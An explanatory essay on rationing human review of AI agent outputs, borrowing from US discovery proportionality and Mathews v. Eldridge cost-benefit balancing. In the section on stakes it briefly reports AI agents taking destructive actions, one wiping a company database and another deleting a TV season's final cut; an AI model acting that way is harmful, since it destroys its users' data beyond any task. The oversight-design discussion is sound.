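# Matching Human Oversight of AI to the Stakes: What Legal Proportionality Offers

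## Why must human oversight of AI be rationed, and what is proportionality?

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to watch what the system produces and to step in when something goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity, meaning that it is somebody's job, and judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. AI systems produce far more than people can read, so someone has to decide which outputs to review closely, which to spot-check and which to leave unchecked. Courts have long made similar decisions about evidence using proportionality, the rule that a burden or procedure should fit the importance of what it serves.

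In an invented example, a team of three people at an online retailer is responsible for one AI agent, a system that acts through software tools as well as writing text. On an ordinary day, the agent drafts 2,000 routine replies to customers, decides 150 refunds and makes ten changes to the production database, which holds the retailer's live orders and accounts. Checking a reply takes one minute, a refund four minutes and a database change half an hour. Checking everything would take 2,900 minutes a day, but the team has only 1,080 if each person can give six hours to the work.

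Figures from real deployments support this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. There appeared to be some human involvement in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and miss any review that customers did later on their own systems. But if irreversible actions are this rare, reviewers have time to examine them properly, provided someone can tell which ones they are.

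Asking a person to approve every action still runs into the limits of human attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the broader problem oversight saturation and notes that it can set in long before any failure reveals it. The report recommends that organisations cap each reviewer's load and, when the queue exceeds the cap, slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

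People also ration their attention without any rule. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who adjusted their checking to the perceived stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Some did this knowingly. Others only realised they had stopped checking when an output turned out to be wrong. If an organisation sets no policy, its staff will therefore still ration review, depending on how busy and how trusting each person is that day.

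### Stakes, probability of error and detectability

Oversight effort is the reviewer time, money and delay involved in an organisation's checks on AI outputs or actions. At the retailer, it includes the 1,080 minutes and the hours a customer waits for a queued refund. How much effort an output deserves depends on three other quantities, which people often treat as one and call "risk".

Stakes are the loss, financial or otherwise, that follows if someone acts on a wrong output. The probability of error is the chance that an output of a given kind is wrong. Detectability is the chance that a reviewer who looks at a wrong output notices the fault. Its complement is the miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that a check lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a check flags.

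The retailer's three kinds of work differ on all of these. A reply with the wrong opening hours may be fairly common, but it does little harm and is obvious to anyone who knows the hours. A wrong refund looks just like a right one until the reviewer opens the order history. A destructive database change is rare and can be ruinous. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Agents can destroy other valuable files too. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

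Experiments show that some AI errors are much harder to detect than others. In the main study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that produced either correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks. Those checks could not have exposed the fault, so spending more time on them would have helped little.

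Reviewers are also more likely to catch larger errors, but they still miss many of them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had falsified some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the falsified ratings and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of the largest errors, which were four points off.

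Whether a reviewer catches an error may also depend on the kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The study tested only software and did not measure false alarms, but omissions are plausibly harder for people to catch too. For example, someone checking a refund reply may not notice that it leaves out the return deadline, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

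A system's accuracy does not determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Faster review does not necessarily mean better review, either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that helped participants find an agent's errors faster. The participants' final accuracy did not meaningfully improve, however, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The test had only 12 participants, so it points to a possible problem but does not reliably measure its size.

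Engineers have scored these quantities separately for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking the ways a product or process can fail, they rate severity, occurrence and detection, then multiply the three scores into a single priority number. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) surveys attempts to automate that scoring. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, rating failures by scope of harm, reversibility, the agent's autonomy and detectability before harm occurs, although the ratings are its authors' judgments and nobody has validated them. Separate scores are useful in practice because they call for different remedies. A high error rate is a reason to fix the agent, while high stakes are a reason to restrict what it may do or to keep a backup. Low detectability calls for a better test,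 since assigning more readers may achieve nothing.

The quantities come together in a short formula. If *p* is the probability of error, *L* the loss from an error that escapes and *d(t)* the chance of catching an error in *t* minutes of review, then

expected loss avoided = *p* × *d(t)* × *L*,

assuming that the reviewer can still prevent the loss once the error comes to light. Suppose 5% of the retailer's replies contain an error and each error costs ten minutes to put right. The expected loss per reply is half a minute, so a minute spent reading it cannot pay for itself even if the reader misses nothing. Suppose one database change in a thousand is destructive and costs 2,000 hours of work. The expected loss per change is two hours, and a half-hour review pays if it catches more than a quarter of the destructive changes. The replies go wrong fifty times as often and deserve far less attention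 per item.

A team with a fixed budget needs to know the marginal benefit of review, which is the expected loss avoided by one more minute of a reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) provides numbers, again from AI reviewers. They checked AI-written drafts that contained either no defect or one wrong figure, and were told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). A complete check took 27 minutes, so it was better than no check when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were defective. But much of the benefit came from the first lookup. Reviewers caught 32% of defects with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

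If 5% of drafts are defective, then at those rates a complete 27-minute check of one draft avoids 30 minutes of expected loss, while spending the same time on one lookup in each of nine drafts avoids about 86 minutes. The detection rates are based on 25 defective drafts at each level of effort, and human reviewers' detection rates may change differently with effort. But where additional effort yields smaller and smaller gains in detection, as it does here, a brief check of many similar items can avoid more loss than a thorough check of a few.

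### Tiers, sampling and escalation

A tier is a class of cases or outputs that receives a preset amount of review. The retailer might put every database change in a tier that gets half an hour of human review before the change goes live, because later review would be too late to stop a nine-second deletion. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and having a person review any that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low in confidence. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use tiers to set the form of oversight. A person takes part in the decisions of higher-risk systems and monitors low-risk ones, intervening when something looks wrong.

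Sampling means reviewing only some members of a class, and the sampling rate is the share reviewed. If the retailer's reviewers check every database change and every refund, they use 900 of their 1,080 minutes. The remaining 180 minutes cover 180 replies, a sampling rate of 9%. They could use that time for targeted review, choosing replies that a score or rule marks as risky, or keep some of it as a random reserve, drawing replies regardless of score. Targeted review may find more errors per hour, but it cannot by itself show how many errors are in the replies that scored as safe. The team also has to estimate the 5% error rate used in the calculation above, and that estimate becomes outdated as the agent and its customers change.

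Escalation means passing an item from a check that takes less effort to one that takes more. The retailer's software could compare every refund with the order record, let the matches through and send the mismatches to a person. That would free much of the 600 minutes now spent on refunds, but the retailer would be relying on the software to miss few bad refunds.

### Proportionality in law

Lawyers use the word proportionality for several related ideas, including punishments that fit the crime and limits on the use of force in war. Three other forms bear on the allocation of review:

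- In US civil cases, judges limit how much evidence each side can demand from the other, weighing six factors that range from the amount of money in dispute to the burden of the search.
- Under due process balancing, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure the government owes people before it takes something from them.
- Under the European three-step test, courts consider whether a measure that restricts a right is suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it and reasonable in its balance of the competing interests.

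US civil cases include a stage before trial called discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant information. Suppose a worker sues a company, believing it dismissed her because of her age. Any proof is probably in the company's own emails, which she has never seen. Discovery lets her lawyers demand documents and written answers from the company and question its managers under oath. The company's lawyers can do the same to her.

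Discovery has no natural stopping point. The worker could ask for one manager's emails from the month of the dismissal, or for every manager's emails from the past ten years. The wider search might turn up a decisive message, but it might also cost the company more than the worker's whole claim is worth, and nobody can know which until someone has read the emails.

The federal rule therefore requires information to be both relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case", according to the text in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. Advocate Magazine's *Proportionality and necessity under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)* explains that relevance alone has not been enough since December 2015. This balancing rule lists factors and leaves a decision-maker to weigh them case by case. A judge can do that for a single dispute over emails,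 but the retailer's team cannot do it 2,000 times a day and would have to settle most of the weighing in advance by setting tiers.

Courts are a plausible source of guidance because they have long had to decide, before knowing what the facts will show, how much fact-finding a dispute deserves. A reviewer choosing which refunds to open is in the same position. Courts also work largely in public, with written criteria that the losing side has a reason to attack, and researchers have evaluated some of the rules. *Much Ado About Nothing*, for example, examines how judges applied the 2015 discovery rule when parties sought evidence in class actions, lawsuits that one or a few people bring on behalf of many.

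A long-standing legal rule may not work in practice. Rule-makers first added proportionality to the federal discovery rules in 1983, when they told courts to limit discovery whose burden outweighed its likely benefit. In 2010, judges and lawyers met at Duke Law School to discuss problems with civil litigation, and one of the main lessons was that courts should start applying this principle, which they had long ignored.

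## How do US courts decide how much evidence-gathering a case deserves?

The federal rule that limits discovery to relevant and proportional information is Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1), which EDRM's *Rule 26* reproduces with the official notes. The information must also be free of privilege, the protection that covers, for example, confidential advice from a lawyer. To decide whether a request is proportional, the parties and the judge consider six factors:

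- how important the issues in the case are
- how much money is in dispute
- how easily each side can get at the relevant information
- what resources each side has
- how much the evidence would help to resolve the issues
- whether the burden or expense of producing it outweighs its likely benefit

### How the wording changed

In 1983, the rules committee tried to curb what it called "over-discovery" by telling judges to limit discovery that was unduly burdensome or expensive given the needs of the case, the amount in controversy, the parties' limited resources and the importance of the issues. The committee noted that trial judges had until then been reluctant to limit discovery. It also made lawyers share the responsibility by having them certify, when they signed a discovery request, response or objection, that it was reasonable by much the same measures.

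In 1993, the committee added two considerations: how important the evidence was to resolving the issues, and whether the burden of gathering it outweighed its likely benefit. For ease of reference, it also split the paragraph in two, separating the definition of what a party could ask for from proportionality, which now appeared among the "limitations". The committee later conceded that the split may have accidentally softened the 1983 rule, since a lawyer could read proportionality as something for a judge to impose afterwards. By 2000, the committee had heard repeatedly that courts were not using the limits as intended, so it added a cross-reference to them that it admitted was "otherwise redundant".

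The 2015 amendment moved the factors back into the definition of what a party may ask for, and added the parties' relative access to information as a factor. In *Proportionality Today*, Allman (2016) explains that the committee also listed the amount in controversy second, after the importance of the issues, so that it would not look like the main consideration in every case. The amendment also removed a phrase about information "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence, which some lawyers and judges had wrongly treated as the definition of what parties could seek.

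Members of the public sent the committee more than 2,000 comments on the draft, and some complained that the factors were ambiguous. Volunteer judges and practicing lawyers then helped to write the Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015). They worked in four teams, each led by one plaintiffs' lawyer and one defense lawyer. The guidelines are not binding, and the volunteers did not agree on every point. The second edition, the Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments* (2018), adds short summaries of hundreds of rulings. The summaries illustrate how judges reason, but they cannot show how often judges reach a given result, because most requests for evidence never come before a judge.

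### The six factors in practice

One dispute over a chief executive's files required a judge to work through all six factors. Oxbow, a group of companies that sells coal and petroleum coke, sued two railroads, alleging that they had conspired to fix fuel surcharges. The railroads wanted Oxbow to search the files of its founder and chief executive, William Koch, for evidence that market forces had raised the cost of shipping. Oxbow, which had already searched the files of 19 other people, objected that searching Koch's would cost $250,000 and turn up many duplicates.

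In *Oxbow Carbon & Minerals LLC et al v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, Magistrate Judge Harvey (2017) had Oxbow test a sample of Koch's documents before he decided whether it must search them all. Removing duplicates and applying search terms cut the 467,614 documents to 82,600, counting attachments. Oxbow reviewed 12,074 of these, drawn from a random tenth of the search hits, and found about 1,300 that the railroads were entitled to see. The estimated total cost fell to $142,000, of which Oxbow had already spent $57,000. Oxbow argued that the yield was too low to justify the full search, while the railroads projected that it would produce about 10,000 useful documents in all. Harvey ordered Oxbow to finish the search at its own expense.

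Judges assess the importance of the issues in "philosophic, social, or institutional terms", a phrase from the 1983 committee note. Oxbow had said publicly that a win could save American shippers and consumers billions of dollars a year, so Harvey counted this factor in favor of the search. Harvey cited *Arrow v. BlueAlly* (2017), in which the factor weighed against discovery because the issues affected only the parties. Other judges do not require a wider effect. Litigation and Trial's *Plaintiff's Guide To Rule 26's Discovery Proportionality Standard*, by a lawyer who represents plaintiffs, quotes *Fassett v. Sears Holdings* (2017), a case about a serious injury. The judge in that case accepted that it raised no constitutional or national question, but gave weight to how serious it was for the people involved.

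The amount in controversy is usually what the plaintiff claims, or could claim in good faith. The railroads put Oxbow's claim at more than $150 million, because antitrust law lets a successful plaintiff recover three times its loss. Harvey did not think a search costing about $140,000, less than 0.1% of that sum, was excessive by comparison. In *Fidelis Group Holdings v. Chalmers Automotive* (2016), by contrast, the claim was barely above $75,000 and the judge refused the requests as disproportionate, according to the Bolch Judicial Institute.

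Sometimes nobody yet knows how much money is at stake, and judges have handled this differently. The Bolch Judicial Institute reports that in *First Niagara Risk Management v. Folino* (2016), the unknown amount counted against the party seeking evidence. In *Gottesman v. Santana* (2017), the defendants argued that preliminary figures showed little money at stake, but the judge found the information relevant partly because the plaintiff needed it to establish the amount. The second approach seems better where the evidence is the only way to find out what is at stake, because otherwise a party could avoid scrutiny by not disclosing the size of the loss.

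The parties' relative access to information matters most when one side holds nearly all the evidence, as an employer does when a dismissed worker sues for age discrimination. The committee wrote that the burden of discovery then often falls more heavily on the side with more information, "and properly so". *The Proportionality Principle after the 2015 Amendments* (Allman, 2020) cites *Doe v. Trustees of Boston College* (2015), where the judge required a stronger showing of burden and expense from the party with better access. In Oxbow's case, the railroads had no other way to get what was in Koch's files. A request is weaker if the party making it can get the information elsewhere. In *Pilver v. Hillsborough County* (2016), the judge found a request disproportionate because the information was available through PACER, the federal courts' online records system.

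Resources include staff and technology as well as money. Oxbow told the court that it could afford the search, so this factor gave Harvey no reason to refuse. Resources mattered more in *Panel Specialists v. Tenawa Haven Processing* (2017), which the Bolch Judicial Institute summarises. The judge turned down a request to a small family business whose only office employee would have had to collect everything, and the material had little value as evidence. But wealth alone does not justify a search. Allman cites *Salazar v. McDonald's* (2016), in which the judge treated the parties' comparative finances as irrelevant. The committee's position is less absolute. It accepts that a poor party may still have to produce evidence and that there are limits to what a rich one must provide.

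The importance of the discovery depends on whether the evidence concerns a central issue and whether it adds to what the parties already have. Judges can refuse a request on this ground even when the information is relevant. In litigation over Bard's blood-clot filters in 2016, the judge refused a search of 13 years of electronic records held by people in foreign countries. The records were only "marginally relevant", and the Bolch Judicial Institute reports that the burden of producing them outweighed their benefit. Allman gives a similar example from a vehicle rollover case, *Pertile v. General Motors* (2016). General Motors did not have to hand over complex modelling software because the plaintiffs had not shown that other evidence was inadequate.

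When judges weigh burden against likely benefit, they often consider what the parties have already done. According to JD Supra, Oxbow had spent $1.391 million on 584,000 documents from the other 19 people, and Harvey thought another $85,000 modest by comparison. But past effort can also count against a request. In *Armstrong Pump v. Hartman* (2016), the judge concluded that after six years of discovery and about 1.5 million pages, the parties had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

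Neither total helps much in predicting what the next search will find. In *Vaigasi v. Solow Management* (2016), a discrimination case in which one plaintiff had asked for 1,027 items, the judge wrote that proportionality focuses on the "marginal utility" of the evidence. Oxbow's sample allowed an estimate of this. The railroads projected that spending the remaining $85,000 would yield about 8,700 more useful documents, at roughly $10 each. That figure is more informative than the $1.391 million, although a count of useful documents does not show how much any of them would matter at trial.

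The factor that weighs burden against benefit also overlaps with the others. JD Supra notes that courts have described it as a final analysis that may combine all the rest, and Allman finds that most disputes depend on it. Some judges go almost directly to this factor. *Two Years in, New E-Discovery Rules Take Root, Albeit Slowly* (Jablonski, 2018) describes a 2017 case in which one party wanted to re-create the scene of a train derailment. The judge refused after focusing on how much the evidence would help and what it would cost the railroad.

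### What makes the rule workable

Courts apply no fixed ratio of burden to benefit, and no factor has a preset weight. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments Concerning Proportionality*, the third edition of the Duke guidelines, retains both points. A judge can therefore approve a $140,000 search in one case and refuse a far cheaper one in another. But this flexibility makes rulings hard for lawyers to predict. Two careful judges may disagree, as they have over whether a case must affect anyone beyond the parties to count as important.

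A party seeking evidence does not have to prove in advance that its request is proportional. If the party holding the documents objects, it explains what a search would cost, and the requesting party explains why the documents matter. The committee reasoned that neither side could do both, since someone who has never seen a company's files can hardly estimate the cost of searching them.

Some judges have asked more of the requesting party. Allman quotes *Gilead Sciences v. Merck* (2016), in which the judge wrote that a party seeking discovery must show proportionality "before anything else". The third edition of the Bolch Judicial Institute's Duke guidelines moves slightly in that direction, adding a sentence that requires the party requesting data to explain how the data will help resolve a disputed matter. This duty applies once a dispute arises, so the party still does not need to make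 its case in advance.

Objections to discovery requests must be specific. The committee wrote that a party may not refuse discovery with a "boilerplate" objection, a stock phrase that would fit any request. In 2015, it also amended Rule 34, which governs requests for documents, to require a party to give its grounds for objecting and say whether it is withholding anything. Some lawyers kept making boilerplate objections, and Litigation and Trial quotes a New York judge who used *Fischer v. Forrest* (2017) to issue a "discovery wake-up call" to the local bar.

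Under the Duke guidelines, a party that objects to the expense should give an informed estimate and explain how it reached the figure. Oxbow's experience supports this, because its estimate fell by 43% once the company had processed the files and reviewed a sample. Judges may also disregard costs a party has brought on itself. In *Wagoner v. Lewis Gale Medical Center* (2016), another case in Litigation and Trial, the medical center objected that producing its emails would be expensive. The judge rejected the objection because the center had not kept them in a form that was easy to search.

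Stakes other than money can outweigh the small size of a claim. The committee gave employment practices and free speech as examples of subjects whose importance may far exceed the sum in dispute. In *Schultz v. Sentinel Insurance* (2016), the insurer described the dispute as a $17,000 case that would benefit only the plaintiff. Litigation and Trial quotes the judge's reply that punitive damages could change the insurer's alleged practices and help many other policyholders. The judge also noted that the insurer held all the information the plaintiff sought. Allman, a former general counsel who writes from a more corporate perspective, likewise reports that the small sum did not exempt the insurer from discovery.

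Judges can also start by allowing only part of a request. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies recommends beginning with the most important issues and the most accessible sources, then using the results to decide whether to go further. In *Harper v. Unum Group* (2016), the judge refused a request for records from every employee who made disability decisions but allowed one limited to five people, the Bolch Judicial Institute reports. In the age-discrimination case, a judge could first order a search of one manager's emails from the month of the dismissal. If those emails contained remarks about the worker's age, the judge would have a much stronger reason to order a search of other managers' emails.

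### Turning the factors into questions about AI outputs

When the online retailer's team sets its tiers, it could turn each factor into a question about a class of output, and ask the same questions about any unusual item that comes up.

| Factor in the rule | Question about an AI output | Example at the retailer | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | Could an error cause harm that money does not measure, or hurt people outside the transaction? | A reply gives wrong safety advice about a child's car seat | Close |
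| Amount in controversy | How much would it cost if someone acted on a wrong output? | One wrong refund, or every refund with the same fault | Strained |
| Access to information | Can the reviewer see what is needed to judge this? | The order history behind a refund | Strained |
| Resources | Does anyone have the time and skill to check this properly? | A reviewer who understands the production database | Strained |
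| Importance of the discovery | Could a review change what happens next? | A check before a database change goes live, while the team can still stop it | Close |
| Burden against likely benefit | Would the next minute of review avoid more loss than it costs? | Half an hour on a database change, or a minute on a routine reply | Close |

The resources question fits least well. In a lawsuit, one side's demands create work for the other, and this factor helps protect a party that cannot handle that work. But the retailer chooses both how much work to give its agent and how many reviewers to employ. If it treated a shortage of reviewers as a reason to check less, its customers could be harmed by its decision to save on staff. The ruling against the medical center that kept its emails badly is a better precedent, since the retailer also caused its own problem. The retailer would do better to slow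 the agent down, as Reid and colleagues recommend when the queue grows too long.

The amount in controversy is a poor guide for a different reason. The claim in a lawsuit usually gives the judge some idea of the sum at stake, but an AI output comes with no such figure. The face value of a single output can also mislead. One wrong $60 refund hardly matters, but if the agent misreads the returns policy the same way every time, the retailer could lose up to $9,000 a day on its 150 refunds. The team needs to estimate the loss from repeating an error as well as from making it once.

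A judge compares the two sides' access to information and can make the side with the documents bear the cost of producing them. Access to information also matters when people oversee AI, but the retailer's reviewer has no opposing side to bear that cost. If the order history is missing, the team has to supply it before deciding how many minutes a refund deserves.

Weighing burden against likely benefit may work better for AI outputs than it does in court. Each lawsuit is different, but the retailer's agent handles similar refunds every day, so the team can measure how often refunds are wrong and how often reviewers notice. The likely benefit of a review already depends on how much harm an error could do and whether the reviewer can see and prevent it, so the team should not score all six questions and add up the results, which would count those factors twice.

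## How can due process balancing be turned into a budget for reviewers?

The discovery rule lists six factors for a judge to weigh. Due process balancing, which governs how much procedure the government owes people, has only three, and they are close enough to measurable quantities that judges have tried putting numbers on them. A team overseeing an AI agent can use the same factors to decide what to review first and when to stop reviewing.

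### The dispute over George Eldridge's benefits

George Eldridge started receiving Social Security disability benefits in June 1968 because of chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972, the state agency monitoring his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him it had tentatively found him no longer disabled, and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. In July, he learned that his benefits would end that month.

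Eldridge could have asked for reconsideration and then for a full hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within the agency. If he had won, he would have received back pay. Instead he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had required a prior hearing for people losing welfare, and two lower courts thought Eldridge deserved the same. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two.

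The justices weighed three factors, which Kubitschek, in *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings*, quotes in full:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would require

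In the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Powell took a narrow view of the private interest. Because back pay would eventually make up for a mistake, Eldridge stood to lose only the use of the money while he waited. Powell accepted that the wait could cause significant hardship, but he expected people who lost disability benefits to be less desperate than people who lost welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need.

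Powell also doubted that a hearing would prevent many mistakes. Decisions about disability usually depended on doctors' reports, X-rays and test results, which a person can assess on paper. The agency already told recipients why it meant to stop their benefits and let them respond in writing. The government would have to pay for more hearings and keep paying ineligible people until their hearings took place. Most recipients would ask for a hearing if their payments continued until then. Nobody could say how much this would cost, but Powell noted that a benefit program has limited resources, so money spent on protecting people who did not qualify might leave less for those who did.

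### How often was the agency wrong?

The two sides in *Mathews v. Eldridge* disagreed about the error rate. Judges had overturned 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3%. In the transcript of the 1975 oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, Solicitor General Robert Bork explained the lower figure for the government. Of about 35,000 people whose benefits the agency had stopped, 1,101 had won at a hearing. He also gave a rate of 12.2%, which compared the agency's first decisions with everything that happened later. Dividing the 1,101 by all of that year's roughly 150,000 disability determinations lowered the rate to 0.7%.

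A review budget needs an error rate that covers every decision in a class. The 58.6% covers only people who appealed, and they presumably had better cases than most. The 3.3% is a share of all decisions, but it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, which makes it too low. It may also be too high in another respect, because some people won by submitting new medical evidence. Between 30% and 40% of the appealed cases involved new medical examinations. Powell therefore treated the reversal rates as relevant but not decisive.

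Kubitschek, a lawyer who had represented hundreds of disability claimants, instead takes the fresh examinations as a sign that the agency often stopped benefits before it had gathered enough evidence. Her reading is more useful for planning reviews. If an AI agent refuses a refund because a photograph is missing from the file, a reviewer can still prevent a loss by asking the customer for the photograph, even if the agent made the best decision it could with what it had.

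The error rate also changed after the ruling. In 1981, the Social Security Administration began re-examining disability recipients on a much larger scale. *Social Security Administration's Program for Reviewing the Continuing Eligibility of Disabled Persons* (Densmore, 1982) gave the Senate figures for 6,683 people who had lost benefits in 1980 and 1981. By March 1982, judges had decided 2,451 of their appeals and restored benefits in 1,647, while about 900 appeals were still waiting. The restored cases already made up 25% of the whole group, more than seven times the rate Bork had given on a similar base. Densmore, an official at Congress's audit office, attributed the high number of terminations mainly to changes in the agency's criteria, some of which had become stricter. Many people whose health had not improved were losing their benefits.

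The losses were also larger than Powell expected. Kubitschek describes a family whose income fell from $900 a month in disability benefits to $244 in public assistance, and who lost their home. Back pay came without interest, and a lawyer could take up to a quarter of it. In 1983, Congress let recipients keep their payments until an administrative law judge had ruled. Collins and Erfle, in *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984*, list the same protection among the main provisions of the following year's reform. The Court had based a lasting rule on estimates that were out of date within six years. A team's estimates could be out of date as soon as it replaces the model behind its AI agent.

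### When is a safeguard worth its cost?

At oral argument, Bork called the question before the Court a "cost-benefit judgment". Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, had already set out how to make such a judgment in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973). He argued that legal procedure should minimise the sum of two costs. One is the cost of errors, which is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it does. The other is the direct cost of running the system, such as the time of lawyers, judges and witnesses. By this standard, spending an extra dollar on procedure to avoid 99 cents of error would make society worse off.

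Posner's argument resembles the Hand formula, a test for negligence that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Under the formula, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. In procedure, the wrong decision takes the place of the accident and the hearing takes the place of the precaution. Few hearings prevent every error, however, so the comparison should use only the part of the probability that the hearing removes. A safeguard is worth adding when

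reduction in the probability of error × loss from an error > cost of the safeguard.

Posner (1982), in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*, a case about towing illegally parked cars, used a rougher version. He multiplied the value of what the owner might lose by the probability of losing it by mistake if there were no safeguard, which in effect assumes that the safeguard prevents every mistake. Even so, he found the benefit very small, because the owner lost the use of a car for only a few hours and police officers rarely made mistakes about illegal parking. The burden on the city was much greater than the expense of a hearing, because an owner who received advance notice would move the car and the city could no longer tow it. Delay can do similar harm in AI oversight. If a customer needs an answer before a parcel leaves the warehouse, holding the reply for review may make it useless.

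Fifteen years later, Posner (1997) worked through a case with numbers in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*. Chicago had stopped requiring police officers to attend hearings about the parking tickets they wrote, and drivers argued that this denied them due process. The city issued 4 million tickets a year and held about 67,000 hearings in person. Posner supposed that the number of hearings would double if officers had to attend, since drivers would hope the officer wouldn't turn up. He also assumed that officers would attend half of the hearings. At two hours per hearing, attendance would take 134,000 hours a year, the work of 67 full-time officers.

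To estimate the benefit, Posner supposed that a hearing without the police officer wrongly found the driver liable 5% of the time, and that the officer's presence would halve that rate. The average fine was $55, so attendance would save a driver $55 × 0.025, or $1.38 per hearing, which is about 69 cents for each hour of police time. Posner admitted that his figures were inexact, but they could be far off without changing the conclusion. A benefit ten times as large would still be less than $7 an hour, and the city paid even its part-time hearing officers $35 an hour. Those hearing officers could also summon the police officer in the rare case that needed it.

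### Dignity and equality

Soon after the ruling, Mashaw objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the Court had focused on technique and neglected value. He wanted the justices to consider the different theories of value that the due process clause reflects. A calculation like the Court's tends to leave out values such as dignity and equality.

A woman who loses her income without anyone listening to her has been treated badly, even if the decision was correct. But in the economic version of the test, a hearing is worth only the errors it prevents, so one that never changes a decision is worth nothing. Adding up losses also hides who bears them. A safeguard may be worth its cost for people with large claims but not for people with small ones, even if the agency makes more mistakes on the small claims.

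Posner wrote in 1973 that his method could accommodate aims unrelated to economic efficiency, as long as someone could in principle put a price on failing to achieve them. A court could then add the value of being heard to the benefit of a hearing. In practice, people may never agree on that price, and it is easy to leave out. In the Chicago case, Posner himself counted only the fine as the harm to a wrongly fined driver.

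Another reply is in Powell's opinion, where he wrote that financial cost alone could not settle what due process required. But none of his three factors clearly covers the value of being heard. Kubitschek accepts the three factors but argues that the Court misjudged the facts. She believes Eldridge would have won if the Court had estimated the risk and the hardship accurately. If she is right, better estimates would remove much of the unfairness that critics saw in the result. They would not help someone for whom a hearing would not change the outcome.

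Assigning a numerical value seems reasonable for harms that vary in size, such as the distress of going without income for two months. It works less well for dignity, because listening to one person does not make up for ignoring another. A team can instead treat dignity and equality as minimum guarantees, set aside the reviewer time they require, and use the formula to allocate the rest.

### Ranking work by its benefit per minute

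The Hand formula tests one safeguard at a time, but a team with limited hours has to choose among many reviews that would each be worthwhile. Posner saw the same problem in Milwaukee, where, outside emergencies, the city towed illegally parked cars only if their owners had at least two unpaid tickets. He thought it sensible to concentrate limited police time on repeat offenders.

For a more exact rule, the team can match the three factors in *Mathews* to the earlier formula for expected loss avoided. The risk of error is *p*, the private interest is *L*, and the probable value of the safeguard depends on *d*, which here covers fixing the error as well as catching it. The main burden is *t*, the minutes that a review takes. Dividing the loss avoided by those minutes gives

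benefit per minute = *p* × *L* × *d* / *t*.

Powell's reasoning about back pay helps to define *L*. If the retailer can correct a mistake later, *L* is only the harm that the correction would not repair. This harm may be small if a refund arrives a week late, but very large if the agent deletes a database. *L* must also include other people's losses. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer keeps the money, so it would see no reason to check if it counted only its own losses.

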